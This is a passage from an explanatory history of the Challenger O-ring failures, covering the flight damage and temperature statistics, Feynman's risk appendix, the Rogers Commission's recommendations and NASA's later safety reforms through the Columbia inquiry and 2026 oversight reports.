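Thiokol based its 53°F limit on Flight 51-C, a cold flight in January 1985. Gas damaged two of the flight's field joints, and in one of them heat reached the secondary ring for the first time. In February Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way. It still judged that the condition, though "not desirable", "is acceptable". An 18-page briefing at Marshall included the temperature effect, but by the time the analysis reached the higher Level I review on 21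 February, it had been cut to one page that did not mention temperature.

The damage on Flight 51-B, in April, should have been harder to explain away. When Thiokol opened one of the flight's nozzle joints in June, it found that the primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had evidently never sealed. The secondary ring had also eroded but had held. Marshall concluded that a leak check at 100 pounds per square inch had missed a faulty primary ring, and it relied on the 200-pound check from then on.

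At a hearing, Ride told Mulloy that if the erosion analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the analysis for the field joint was suspect too. Mulloy answered that the field joints already had the higher-pressure check. His answer addressed how a faulty ring might escape notice, but not whether the calculations were reliable. Mulloy was much more critical in a 1988 interview that Dunar and Waring quote, saying that if there had been a "fatal error", it was accepting this kind of damage.

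Marshall imposed the launch constraint of July 1985 in response to this nozzle damage, and placed no equivalent constraint on the field joint. Mulloy treated the constraint as a duty to review the latest data before each flight, and he issued six waivers, from flight 51-F in July to 61-C the following January. NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints to Level II, but the commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in any flight readiness briefing.

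In December 1985 Marshall's engineering director wanted long-standing items in the problem tracking system closed, and Thiokol asked Marshall to close the erosion reports while its engineers were still looking for a repair. Rogers asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request, why he would close an unsolved problem. "Because I was asked to do it," Russell said. Marshall's staff entered the problem as closed on 23 January 1986. Mulloy called this a mistake. He said that the constraint had still applied to Challenger and that he had waived it again, but that the closure had kept it out of the flight review. This is hard to reconcile with the dates, since the final entry came eight days after the Level I review. An 18 December entry noting Thiokol's request may have had the same effect. The commission found no record of a waiver for Challenger's last flight.

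Thiokol's engineers expressed more alarm inside the company. Boisjoly wrote to Lund on 31 July that without immediate action the company risked losing a flight. A task force started work in August, but it had only five full-time engineers in a company of 2,500. In October Ebeling began a progress report with the word "HELP!" According to Dunar and Waring, nobody at Marshall saw these internal memos. They also quote a sociologist's calculation that Thiokol could earn up to 14 percent of the contract's value for low cost and prompt delivery, and at most 1 percent for safety.

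Marshall and Thiokol managers gave headquarters its fullest account of the joint in Washington on 19 August 1985. They listed every known case of damage, including erosion of 5 of 111 primary rings in field joints and 12 of 47 in nozzle joints. They ranked the field joint as the greatest concern, because its secondary ring might not stop a leak, and recommended reducing joint rotation as soon as possible. Their long-term changes would take 27 months. They said it was safe to fly in the meantime if every joint passed the 200-pound leak check. Marshall had already ordered 72 steel case segments with an extra lip to limit the rotation.

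The briefing did not mention the effect of cold on the O-rings. In bench tests that spring, Thiokol had found that an O-ring at 75°F lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes. A draft conclusion stated that lower temperatures made the sealing problem worse. Dunar and Waring report that Marshall evidently told Thiokol to delete the sentence.

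### Temperature and damage in 24 flights

The commission's damage table can be used to check what the flight history could have shown on 27 January. Seven of the 24 earlier flights had heat damage in a field joint, at joint temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. These temperatures are spread fairly evenly from cold to warm, and the participants that night mostly compared the flights at 53 and 75°F. Judging whether cold makes damage more likely also requires the undamaged flights, all of which had joint temperatures of 66°F or above. The commission therefore correctly counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

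In some retellings, including the statistics lesson *Case study*, the engineers presented a graph of the flights with damage at the teleconference and left out those without because they considered them uninformative. But Dunar and Waring write that Thiokol's charts did not plot damage against temperature.

If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would fall at random among the 24. The coldest flight would then have a 7 in 24 chance of being one of them. If it was, the next coldest would have a 6 in 23 chance, and the two after that would have chances of 5 in 22 and 4 in 21. The chance that all four were damaged is the product of these, about 1 in 300.

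That figure overstates the case somewhat, because the commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data. One of the twenty warmer flights also proves nothing, since its boosters sank and nobody could inspect them. A more serious complication is that all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the leak-check pressure, which could itself cause damage. The same calculation can allow for some of this:

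| Flights and joints counted | Damaged, four coldest | Damaged, warmer flights | Chance of all four coldest being damaged at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 flights, field joints | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 | 1 in 304 |
| Without the lost boosters | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 | 1 in 253 |
| Only flights with the 200-pound check on field joints | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 | 1 in 91 |
| Without the lost boosters, all joints | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 | 1 in 9 |

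The link between cold and joint damage weakens but remains after accounting for the change in leak-check pressure. It nearly disappears when nozzle joints are counted along with field joints, because nozzle joints were often damaged in warm weather. Thiokol and Marshall combined the two kinds on 27 January, which helps to explain how competent people could look at the flight history and see no trend.

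The commission overstated the evidence when it wrote that damage became almost a certainty below 65°F. All four flights launched below that temperature had damage, but so small a sample is compatible with a true rate of only about one in two. Three test motors fired at 40 to 49°F were also undamaged, although their extra putty makes them weak evidence about launches. Even near-certain damage to a ring would not have made the loss of a shuttle nearly certain.

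In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated how the risk of a catastrophic field-joint failure varied with temperature. They used data from the 23 flights with inspected boosters to fit a logistic regression, a curve relating temperature to the probability of damage. They then estimated the chances of the further steps from a damaged primary ring to a failed joint. At 31°F, the temperature the commission's table lists for Challenger, they put the probability of a catastrophic failure at 13 percent or more. They estimated that waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 percent.

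The 13 percent estimate is much less certain than it looks. The coldest earlier flight was at 53°F, so the curve has to be extended 22 degrees beyond the data. At 31°F the flight data are compatible with damage to anything from about a quarter of the primary field-joint rings to nearly all of them. The later steps in the calculation rest on even fewer cases. The paper's distribution for the risk at 31°F had a median of at least 13 percent and a mean of at least 16 percent, which reflects a long tail of higher risks. Still, a manager did not need a precise figure to see that the launch would be far colder than any before it. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit, a National Research Council panel, later used the same O-rings as a worked example of trend analysis and numerical risk assessment.

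### Feynman's Appendix F

Feynman thought NASA's problems with numbers extended well beyond the O-rings. In Appendix F he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. He compared this with the record of earlier rockets, about 1 in 25 of which had failed. He thought mature designs and special care might bring the failure rate somewhat below 1 in 100. For the main engines, Marshall's engineers estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 300, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000.

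Feynman also objected to NASA's use of the term "safety factor". Gas had burned about a third of the way through the radius of an O-ring, and tests suggested that a ring failed only when the cut was about three times as deep. Managers called this a safety factor of three. Feynman argued that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a load the bridge was meant to carry, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it stays up, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. Likewise, the O-rings were not designed to burn. He was equally critical of the erosion calculations, which relied on a curve fitted to test results that differed from it by as much as a factor of two in either direction. At a hearing, he had compared continuing to fly after each lucky escape to "a kind of Russian roulette".

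By his own account, Feynman threatened to take his name off the commission's report if it did not include his appendix. After some bargaining over the wording, the commission published it in the second volume under his name alone. The appendix therefore represents one member's view, and its figure of 1 in 100 is an informed opinion that was not based on formal analysis.

The shuttle's later record supports him on the main point. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the risk on each flight had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been about 39 percent. Two accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and they are compatible with anything from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 550. The record also covers a shuttle that NASA changed after 1986, and Columbia was lost to a different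 cause, damage to its heat shield.

### Were the decision-makers unaware?

The commission opened its chapter on the launch decision by stating that the people who decided to launch did not know about the joint's recent problems. That is hard to accept as written, because the commission found in its next chapter that the August 1985 briefing had given headquarters enough detail "to require corrective action" before another shuttle flew.

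Headquarters had other information too. Weeks had signed the exemption in 1983, and Level I had accepted erosion in March 1984. The following month Hans Mark, NASA's deputy administrator, asked Marshall for a formal review of how crews sealed the joints. The request eventually led to the August 1985 briefing, but Mark had left the agency by then. A headquarters engineer was at Thiokol's plant when workers found the damage from flight 51-B, and Weeks had a memo about it within three days.

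The claim is better supported for particular people and particular facts. Moore and Aldrich did not know of the launch constraint, its waivers, or Thiokol's concern about cold after flight 51-C. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told investigators that he would have insisted on a design change in 1982 if he had known that the joint lacked a dependable backup. NASA as an organisation knew that the rings were burning and that the secondary ring might not seal, but its top launch officials lacked the evidence about temperature, which mattered most on 28 January.

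The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), published that October, attributed the accident mainly to "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years" by senior people at NASA and its contractors, rather than to poor communication. The committee had the commission's database and held ten hearings of its own. It agreed that Marshall should have passed on Thiokol's concern about the cold, but found that information about the joint had reached all levels of shuttle management. No one had proposed grounding the shuttle. The committee also worried that NASA's internal system already circulated too much information with too little sorting, in which case a rule requiring more reports would not have helped much.

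This is the better explanation for the months after August 1985, when headquarters had enough information to stop flying but did not. It works less well for the night before the launch, because Aldrich could not consider an objection that nobody had told him about.

Dunar and Waring go further in Marshall's defence. They argue that the commission oversimplified events by dismissing what Marshall's people said. In their account, the engineers and managers had studied the joint, sincerely concluded that it was safe, and told their superiors so. When they stayed silent, it was because they were confident, not because they were conspiring. The documents largely support the claim of sincerity, since managers who expected a disaster would hardly have presented the damage to headquarters in such detail. But the chapter relies heavily on the later recollections of people who had been criticised.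 Sincerity is also not a complete defence, because Level I's confidence depended on what Marshall chose to report, and Marshall twice left out the temperature. Dunar and Waring also concede that the confidence rested on weak engineering analysis.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered the most influential explanation of how such confidence could grow. She rejected the view that managers knowingly broke rules to keep to a schedule. The waivers that looked like violations to outsiders were an established and documented procedure inside NASA. Each time a ring came back damaged, engineers analysed the damage, found a reason to think it tolerable, and recorded that judgement in a formal review. After that, only damage that looked worse than the last accepted case caused alarm. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She also argued that specialised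 offices and condensed briefings kept information from reaching senior officials, without anyone intending to conceal it.

The flight reviews of late 1985 fit her account closely. Mulloy reported erosion to Level I as within previous experience. For the last two flights before Challenger's, he reported no flight anomalies, although both had damaged rings. The damage on flight 51-B fits less well, because it far exceeded the engineers' predictions and they accepted it within weeks. Rule-following also can't explain why Marshall's managers never reported the launch constraint to Level II, although the rules required it.

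## The nine recommendations and what NASA did with them

If Vaughan was right, preventing another accident would take more than a new joint and a few new managers. The commission's recommendations went much further than those changes. Its members adopted all nine unanimously and asked NASA to report to the president on its progress after a year. The table summarises the published recommendations and the finding each one addresses.

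| Recommendation | Main demands | Finding it answers |
|---|---|---|
| I. Joint design | Change the joint; rule out no option early because of schedule, cost or existing hardware; test over the full range of conditions; have the National Research Council oversee the work | The joint was faulty and too sensitive to cold, fit, reuse and other factors |
| II. Management | Give the programme manager authority over shuttle money and work at the centres; move astronauts into management; create a safety panel | Project managers felt they answered to their own centres, and money and information bypassed the programme manager |
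| III. Critical parts | Review every part whose failure could destroy the shuttle or end a mission; have a National Research Council panel audit the review | NASA and Thiokol had come to treat a known fault as an acceptable risk |
| IV. Safety organisation | Create a safety office under an associate administrator, with direct authority across NASA, enough staff and independence from the programmes | Safety staff were too few, answered to the managers they checked and missed the trend in O-ring damage |
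| V. Communications | End Marshall's isolation; write a policy on launch constraints; record readiness reviews and Mission Management Team meetings; include the crew's commander | Marshall's managers did not give others full and timely information |
| VI. Landing | Improve tyres, brakes and nosewheel steering; plan no landings at Kennedy until they meet set criteria | The landing systems had too little safety margin |
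| VII. Abort and escape | Give crews a way out during controlled gliding flight; make a runway landing possible after more kinds of engine failure | NASA had considered escape options several times and rejected them as impractical or too costly |
| VIII. Flight rate | Match the number of flights to resources; control late cargo changes; stop relying on a single launcher | Reliance on the shuttle put relentless pressure on NASA to fly more often |
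| IX. Maintenance | Track the performance of Criticality 1 parts; stop waiving structural inspections; stop taking parts from one Orbiter to supply another | Spare parts were short and maintenance was falling behind |

The National Research Council is the arm of the US national academies that advises the government. The Rogers Commission based recommendations VI and VII on its wider review of shuttle hazards, including some that the astronaut office had raised.

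### The silent safety programme

After many hours of testimony, the commission realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference, and none sat on the Mission Management Team during the countdown. The commission titled its chapter on the subject "The Silent Safety Program".

NASA employed safety engineers to look for hazards, reliability engineers to judge whether parts would work, and quality staff to check the hardware. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for all three functions and had a staff of 20. One staff member spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

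At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. A quality official who sided with Thiokol's engineers on 27 January would have contradicted George Hardy, the director's deputy. At Kennedy, most safety offices answered to supervisors whose job was to get the shuttle ready to fly. Johnson had plenty of safety engineers, but they lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware.

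Level II had also been getting less information about problems from Level III. Until March 1983, Level III had to report problems and trends in all flight-critical hardware to Level II. A rule change then limited this to hardware that projects shared and to the places where their parts connected. Marshall kept issuing monthly lists of open problems, but in 1984 and 1985 it sent only one copy to Johnson, to an engineer in flight control.

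The safety staff also did not look for patterns. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's head of reliability and quality assurance, conceded that his people had the O-ring data and that, when assembled properly, it "just jumps off the page at you". The commission listed several changes that might explain the more frequent damage. NASA had stopped inspecting O-rings at the launch site, changed the putty and the way crews laid it, raised the leak-check pressure, reused more motor cases and hired a new contractor to assemble the boosters. The commission thought safety staff should have found out which of these was responsible.

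Jesse Moore, the Level I official, was misled as a result. At a readiness review in July 1985, project managers told him that raising the leak-check pressure to 200 pounds per square inch would minimise or eliminate erosion. By then NASA had used that pressure on four nozzle joints, and all four had eroded. The commission concluded that the increased pressure promoted erosion.

The commission believed that an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident. That is plausible, because plotting the damage flight by flight needed no new research, only someone assigned to do it. But the chapter also gives reason not to expect too much from a stronger safety office, since safety officials could share the programme's assumptions as easily as anyone else. Johnson's own director of safety, reliability and quality assurance had submitted the 1983 change that cut reporting to Level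 II. He later explained that the old requirements had not been productive once the shuttle was in regular service.

Two outside checks had also failed. Congress had created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, but the commission found no sign that the panel had ever examined the booster joint in detail. A separate crew safety panel of engineers, managers and astronauts met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 but had lapsed by 1981. The commission therefore wanted a strong central office and a working panel on flight operations.

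### Schedule pressure and spare parts

NASA had cut its safety staff partly because it considered the shuttle "operational" after four test flights. The same belief shaped the schedule. In 1985 NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985, and according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, even nine strained the system. NASA had scheduled 15 for 1986.

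Customers added to the strain because NASA usually let them change flights and never charged the penalties it was entitled to. When the owners of the Westar satellite asked for a later launch, the main cargo changed on four missions. More than 20 percent of major cargo changes came in the last five months before launch, when each could raise the resources a flight needed by about 30 percent. The delays then affected crew training, the last step. Harold Draughon, who managed mission integration at Johnson, said he spent more than half his time on minor late additions, and told the commission he was working on chicken eggs instead of rocket stages.

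The shortage of spare parts was partly deliberate. NASA had received only 32,000 of the 50,000 items it needed for 12 flights a year, and in October 1985 it cut $83.3 million from an Orbiter logistics requirement of $285.3 million. Putting off $11.2 million of purchases in 1986 would cost the same sum in 1987 and another $21.6 million in 1988, for a total of about three times the amount saved.

Kennedy's crews made up the shortage by taking parts from other Orbiters. Challenger needed about 300 parts before its last flight, and 45 of them, including a fuel cell, came from other Orbiters. Each transfer doubled the work and created another chance of damage. Horace Lamberth, Kennedy's director of shuttle engineering, expected the shortage to bring the programme "to our knees" that spring, because no Orbiter would be available to take parts from.

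Flights also came too close together for NASA to learn from them. Challenger's final readiness review took place while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. That shuttle returned with serious brake damage, but the manager responsible for the brakes did not learn how bad the damage was until two days after Challenger's launch. Challenger was due to make the first landing at Kennedy since brake trouble there in April 1985.

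None of this proves that the schedule decided the launch on 28 January. The commission wrote only that commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". It firmly rejected the rumour that someone outside NASA had ordered the launch, perhaps so that the crew could appear during the president's State of the Union address. Everyone with a key role in the decision denied any such pressure under oath, and the staff who would have arranged a broadcast said nobody had planned one. People who had given in to pressure might also have denied it, but the crew's schedule supports their account, since none of its three live telecasts was connected with the speech.

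### Rebuilding the joint

In NASA's *Actions to Implement the Recommendations* (1986), dated 14 July, the agency agreed with the commission and set out a timetable. Marshall had been leading a redesign of the joint since March. The new design, which the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, described in GAO's *Space Shuttle Accident* (1987), dealt with most of the weaknesses the investigation had found:

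| Weakness in the old joint | Change |
|---|---|
| Tang and clevis pulled apart under pressure | A "capture feature" on the tang to limit the movement |
| The secondary O-ring was an unreliable backup | A third O-ring |
| Cold stiffened the rubber | Heaters to keep the seals at 75°F or above |
| Rain could get in and freeze | An outer weather seal |
| Putty could hold back the gas or channel it at the O-ring | A new insulation seal in place of the putty |

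The capture feature used the same idea as the extra lip on the 72 case segments that Marshall had ordered in 1985. This made the redesign quicker but raised a problem under the Commission's recommendation that schedule and existing hardware should not rule out a better design too early. NASA made safety its first objective and using existing hardware its second.

The National Research Council's oversight panel, led by former presidential science adviser Guyford Stever, thought the new joint appeared to have fixed the old one's basic weaknesses. But it told GAO that some valid alternatives had not received "serious development effort", and it urged NASA to develop at least one completely different joint in case the new one failed its tests. NASA worked on backup features and began studying an advanced motor.

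The commission had also asked NASA to consider firing test motors upright, as they stand at launch. NASA kept them horizontal, and both the Stever panel and the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel endorsed the choice. NASA also built a second test stand that could reproduce the pull of the struts, which the small rigs of 1986 had left out, and planned six full-scale firings before the next flight. The shuttle flew 110 more times after the accident, and no booster joint caused the loss of a vehicle.

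### New lines of authority

NASA's second progress report, *Implementation of the Recommendations* (June 1987), described "sweeping" changes in people and organisation. NASA had a new administrator, new directors at Marshall, Kennedy and Johnson, and a new booster manager. It also moved control of the shuttle from Johnson to headquarters. Unlike the old programme manager, the single director there controlled the budget. Before the accident, Marshall's head of shuttle projects had answered first to Marshall's own director. He now became a headquarters employee and reported to one of the headquarters director's deputies.

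Under the new rules, a booster manager could no longer impose a launch constraint and then waive it without telling anyone above him, as had happened in 1985. GAO reported that only the shuttle director could waive a constraint on Criticality 1 or 1R hardware, that safety officials could propose constraints, and that every Flight Readiness Review would discuss the constraints. NASA would also videotape those reviews and the Mission Management Team's meetings and publish minutes. These records would help a future investigator, but the practice would not have captured the teleconference of 27 January, which was neither kind of meeting.

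The new safety office began in July 1986 under George Rodney, who came from Martin Marietta, the company that built the External Tank. He reported directly to NASA's administrator. NASA said it had abolished the chief engineer's office and given the safety functions to Rodney. Marshall and Kennedy took reliability and quality staff out of their engineering organisations. According to figures GAO obtained, NASA's own safety and quality staff grew from 1,092 in 1986 to 1,314 in 1987. In June 1987 NASA opened a confidential channel, of a kind Thiokol's engineers had lacked, through which employees and contractors could report dangers that normal management had not dealt with. It was modelled on one for airline safety. Rodney's office also drew up NASA's *Lessons Learned From Challenger* (1988), with a companion volume for the planned space station.

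The commission had asked for an office with "direct authority" over safety throughout NASA, but the safety directors at the centres reported to their centre directors and had only "direct access" to Rodney. Although they no longer worked for the engineers they checked, their centres still had hardware to deliver.

The safety panel had a similar weakness. The commission wanted it to report to the programme manager, but NASA had it report to Rodney to make it more independent. Its chairman, the astronaut Bryan O'Connor, was also an assistant manager in the shuttle programme, where he answered to one of the deputy directors. NASA presented his dual role as a way to satisfy the commission while keeping the panel independent, but he was in effect reviewing an organisation he worked for.

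### What GAO found and the return to flight

GAO divided the nine recommendations into 39 specific ones and judged that NASA had met or was meeting the intent of all of them, but it found six departures from their wording. Two concerned the safety panel's reporting line and its membership. NASA had also not yet set criteria for landing at Kennedy, and it declined to include maintenance procedures in its list of critical items. Finally, NASA would still allow managers to waive structural inspections and take parts from one Orbiter for another, although the commission had asked it to stop both practices. NASA promised to track them, and a board chaired from headquarters would have to approve each transfer of parts.

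NASA reviewed critical parts more thoroughly, cancelling every Criticality 1 and 1R waiver and making the projects justify each one again. The review led NASA to require about 30 changes to the Orbiter's systems, including a latch to hold open the large fuel valves between the Orbiter and the External Tank. During preparations for Challenger's last flight, an operator's error had made one of these valves slam open, and nobody noticed until after the accident.

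NASA planned to fit the Orbiters with stronger brakes and axles and to land them at Edwards Air Force Base in California for the first two years. This meant flying them back to Florida more often, so NASA considered buying a second carrier aircraft. NASA stated in its June 1987 report that it had requested the money, but GAO could find no such request to Congress.

For crew escape, NASA chose a side hatch that explosives could blow off. It then considered two ways to get astronauts clear of the wing, either small rockets that would pull each one out or a curved pole that they would slide along. The shuttle director worried about carrying rockets in the cabin, and NASA eventually chose the pole. It works only when the Orbiter is gliding under control, so it would not have saved Challenger's crew.

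The biggest change in the shuttle's purpose came from President Reagan, who restricted its commercial and foreign cargo to payloads that needed the shuttle or mattered to national security or foreign policy. Other commercial satellites and many military ones moved to expendable rockets. NASA also cancelled the Centaur, a hydrogen-fuelled rocket stage that it had planned to carry in the cargo bay from May 1986, because the stage could not meet the new safety criteria.

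These decisions did more to relieve the pressure than NASA's own forecasts did. In September 1987 the agency still expected to reach 14 flights a year by 1994, though the National Research Council thought that even four Orbiters could sustain only 11 to 13 a year from Kennedy. The shuttle never again flew more than eight times in a calendar year.

Discovery took off on 29 September 1988, 32 months after the accident, and landed safely four days later.

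### The Columbia board's judgement

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the External Tank had struck its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, examined what NASA had done with the 1986 recommendations.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's response on safety had not met the Rogers Commission's intent. The associate administrator for safety had never had direct authority over safety work across the agency, and that work still depended on the programmes and centres for its money. A safety office that has to ask a programme for funds is badly placed to stop that programme's flights. In 1987, GAO had not listed the office's authority among NASA's departures from the recommendations, but it had examined the new offices and reporting lines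 after little more than a year, whereas the board could see how they had worked over 15 years.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had found in its *Review of Shuttle Program Risks*, written while NASA was reorganising the programme, that the safety organisation "remains independent of its line operations". This was true of the organisation chart, but the board was asking who controlled the money and who could overrule whom.

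The board's account of Columbia's flight supports its stricter test. Safety staff did attend the meetings about the foam strike this time, but the board found that they accepted the analysis without challenging it. Engineers who wanted pictures of the wing once again had to show that there was a problem. NASA had also undone one of its main reforms in 1996, when it returned control of the shuttle from headquarters to Johnson. O'Connor, by then the shuttle director, resigned over the move. The board also saw schedule pressure again, this time from a space station deadline of February 2004.

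The Columbia board treated NASA's organisation as just as important a cause as the foam. In a history comparing the accident reports, NASA (2006) credits this partly to Vaughan's urging and notes that the Columbia report "went even further" than the Challenger one.

To strengthen safety oversight, the board called for a technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide all waivers, with its own funding and no responsibility for schedule or cost. It also wanted headquarters to have direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. NASA accepted the recommendations. It set up an engineering and safety centre at its Langley laboratory in Virginia to run independent tests and analyses, and gave its chief engineer authority over technical standards. It later divided that authority among engineering, safety and medical officials who reported to people outside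 the programmes. NASA notes that Congress required the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to report every year on the agency's safety culture and its compliance with the board's recommendations.

### Safety oversight in 2026

The panel's report for 2025, which NASA released in February 2026, credited the agency with safe space station operations and better oversight of its Moon programme. But it named technical authority, the workforce, budgets and the way NASA buys spacecraft among the agency's biggest challenges. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* lists the panel's four principles for technical authority: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders. The first closely resembles what the Columbia board demanded in 2003.

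NASA now buys some crewed flights as a service from companies that own the spacecraft. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that the panel warned such contracts blur who is accountable for safety. The panel also asked NASA to declare mishaps and serious close calls promptly. The crewed test of Boeing's Starliner capsule launched in June 2024, but NASA did not classify it as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until February 2026.

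According to SpaceQ, budget cuts will leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960, and the panel warned that the agency was losing the expertise to oversee its contractors. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, welcomed the report and said the agency would restore technical skills by turning contractor jobs into civil service posts. He also plans to launch more often, so the 1986 recommendation to limit the flight rate to what NASA's resources allowed is relevant again.
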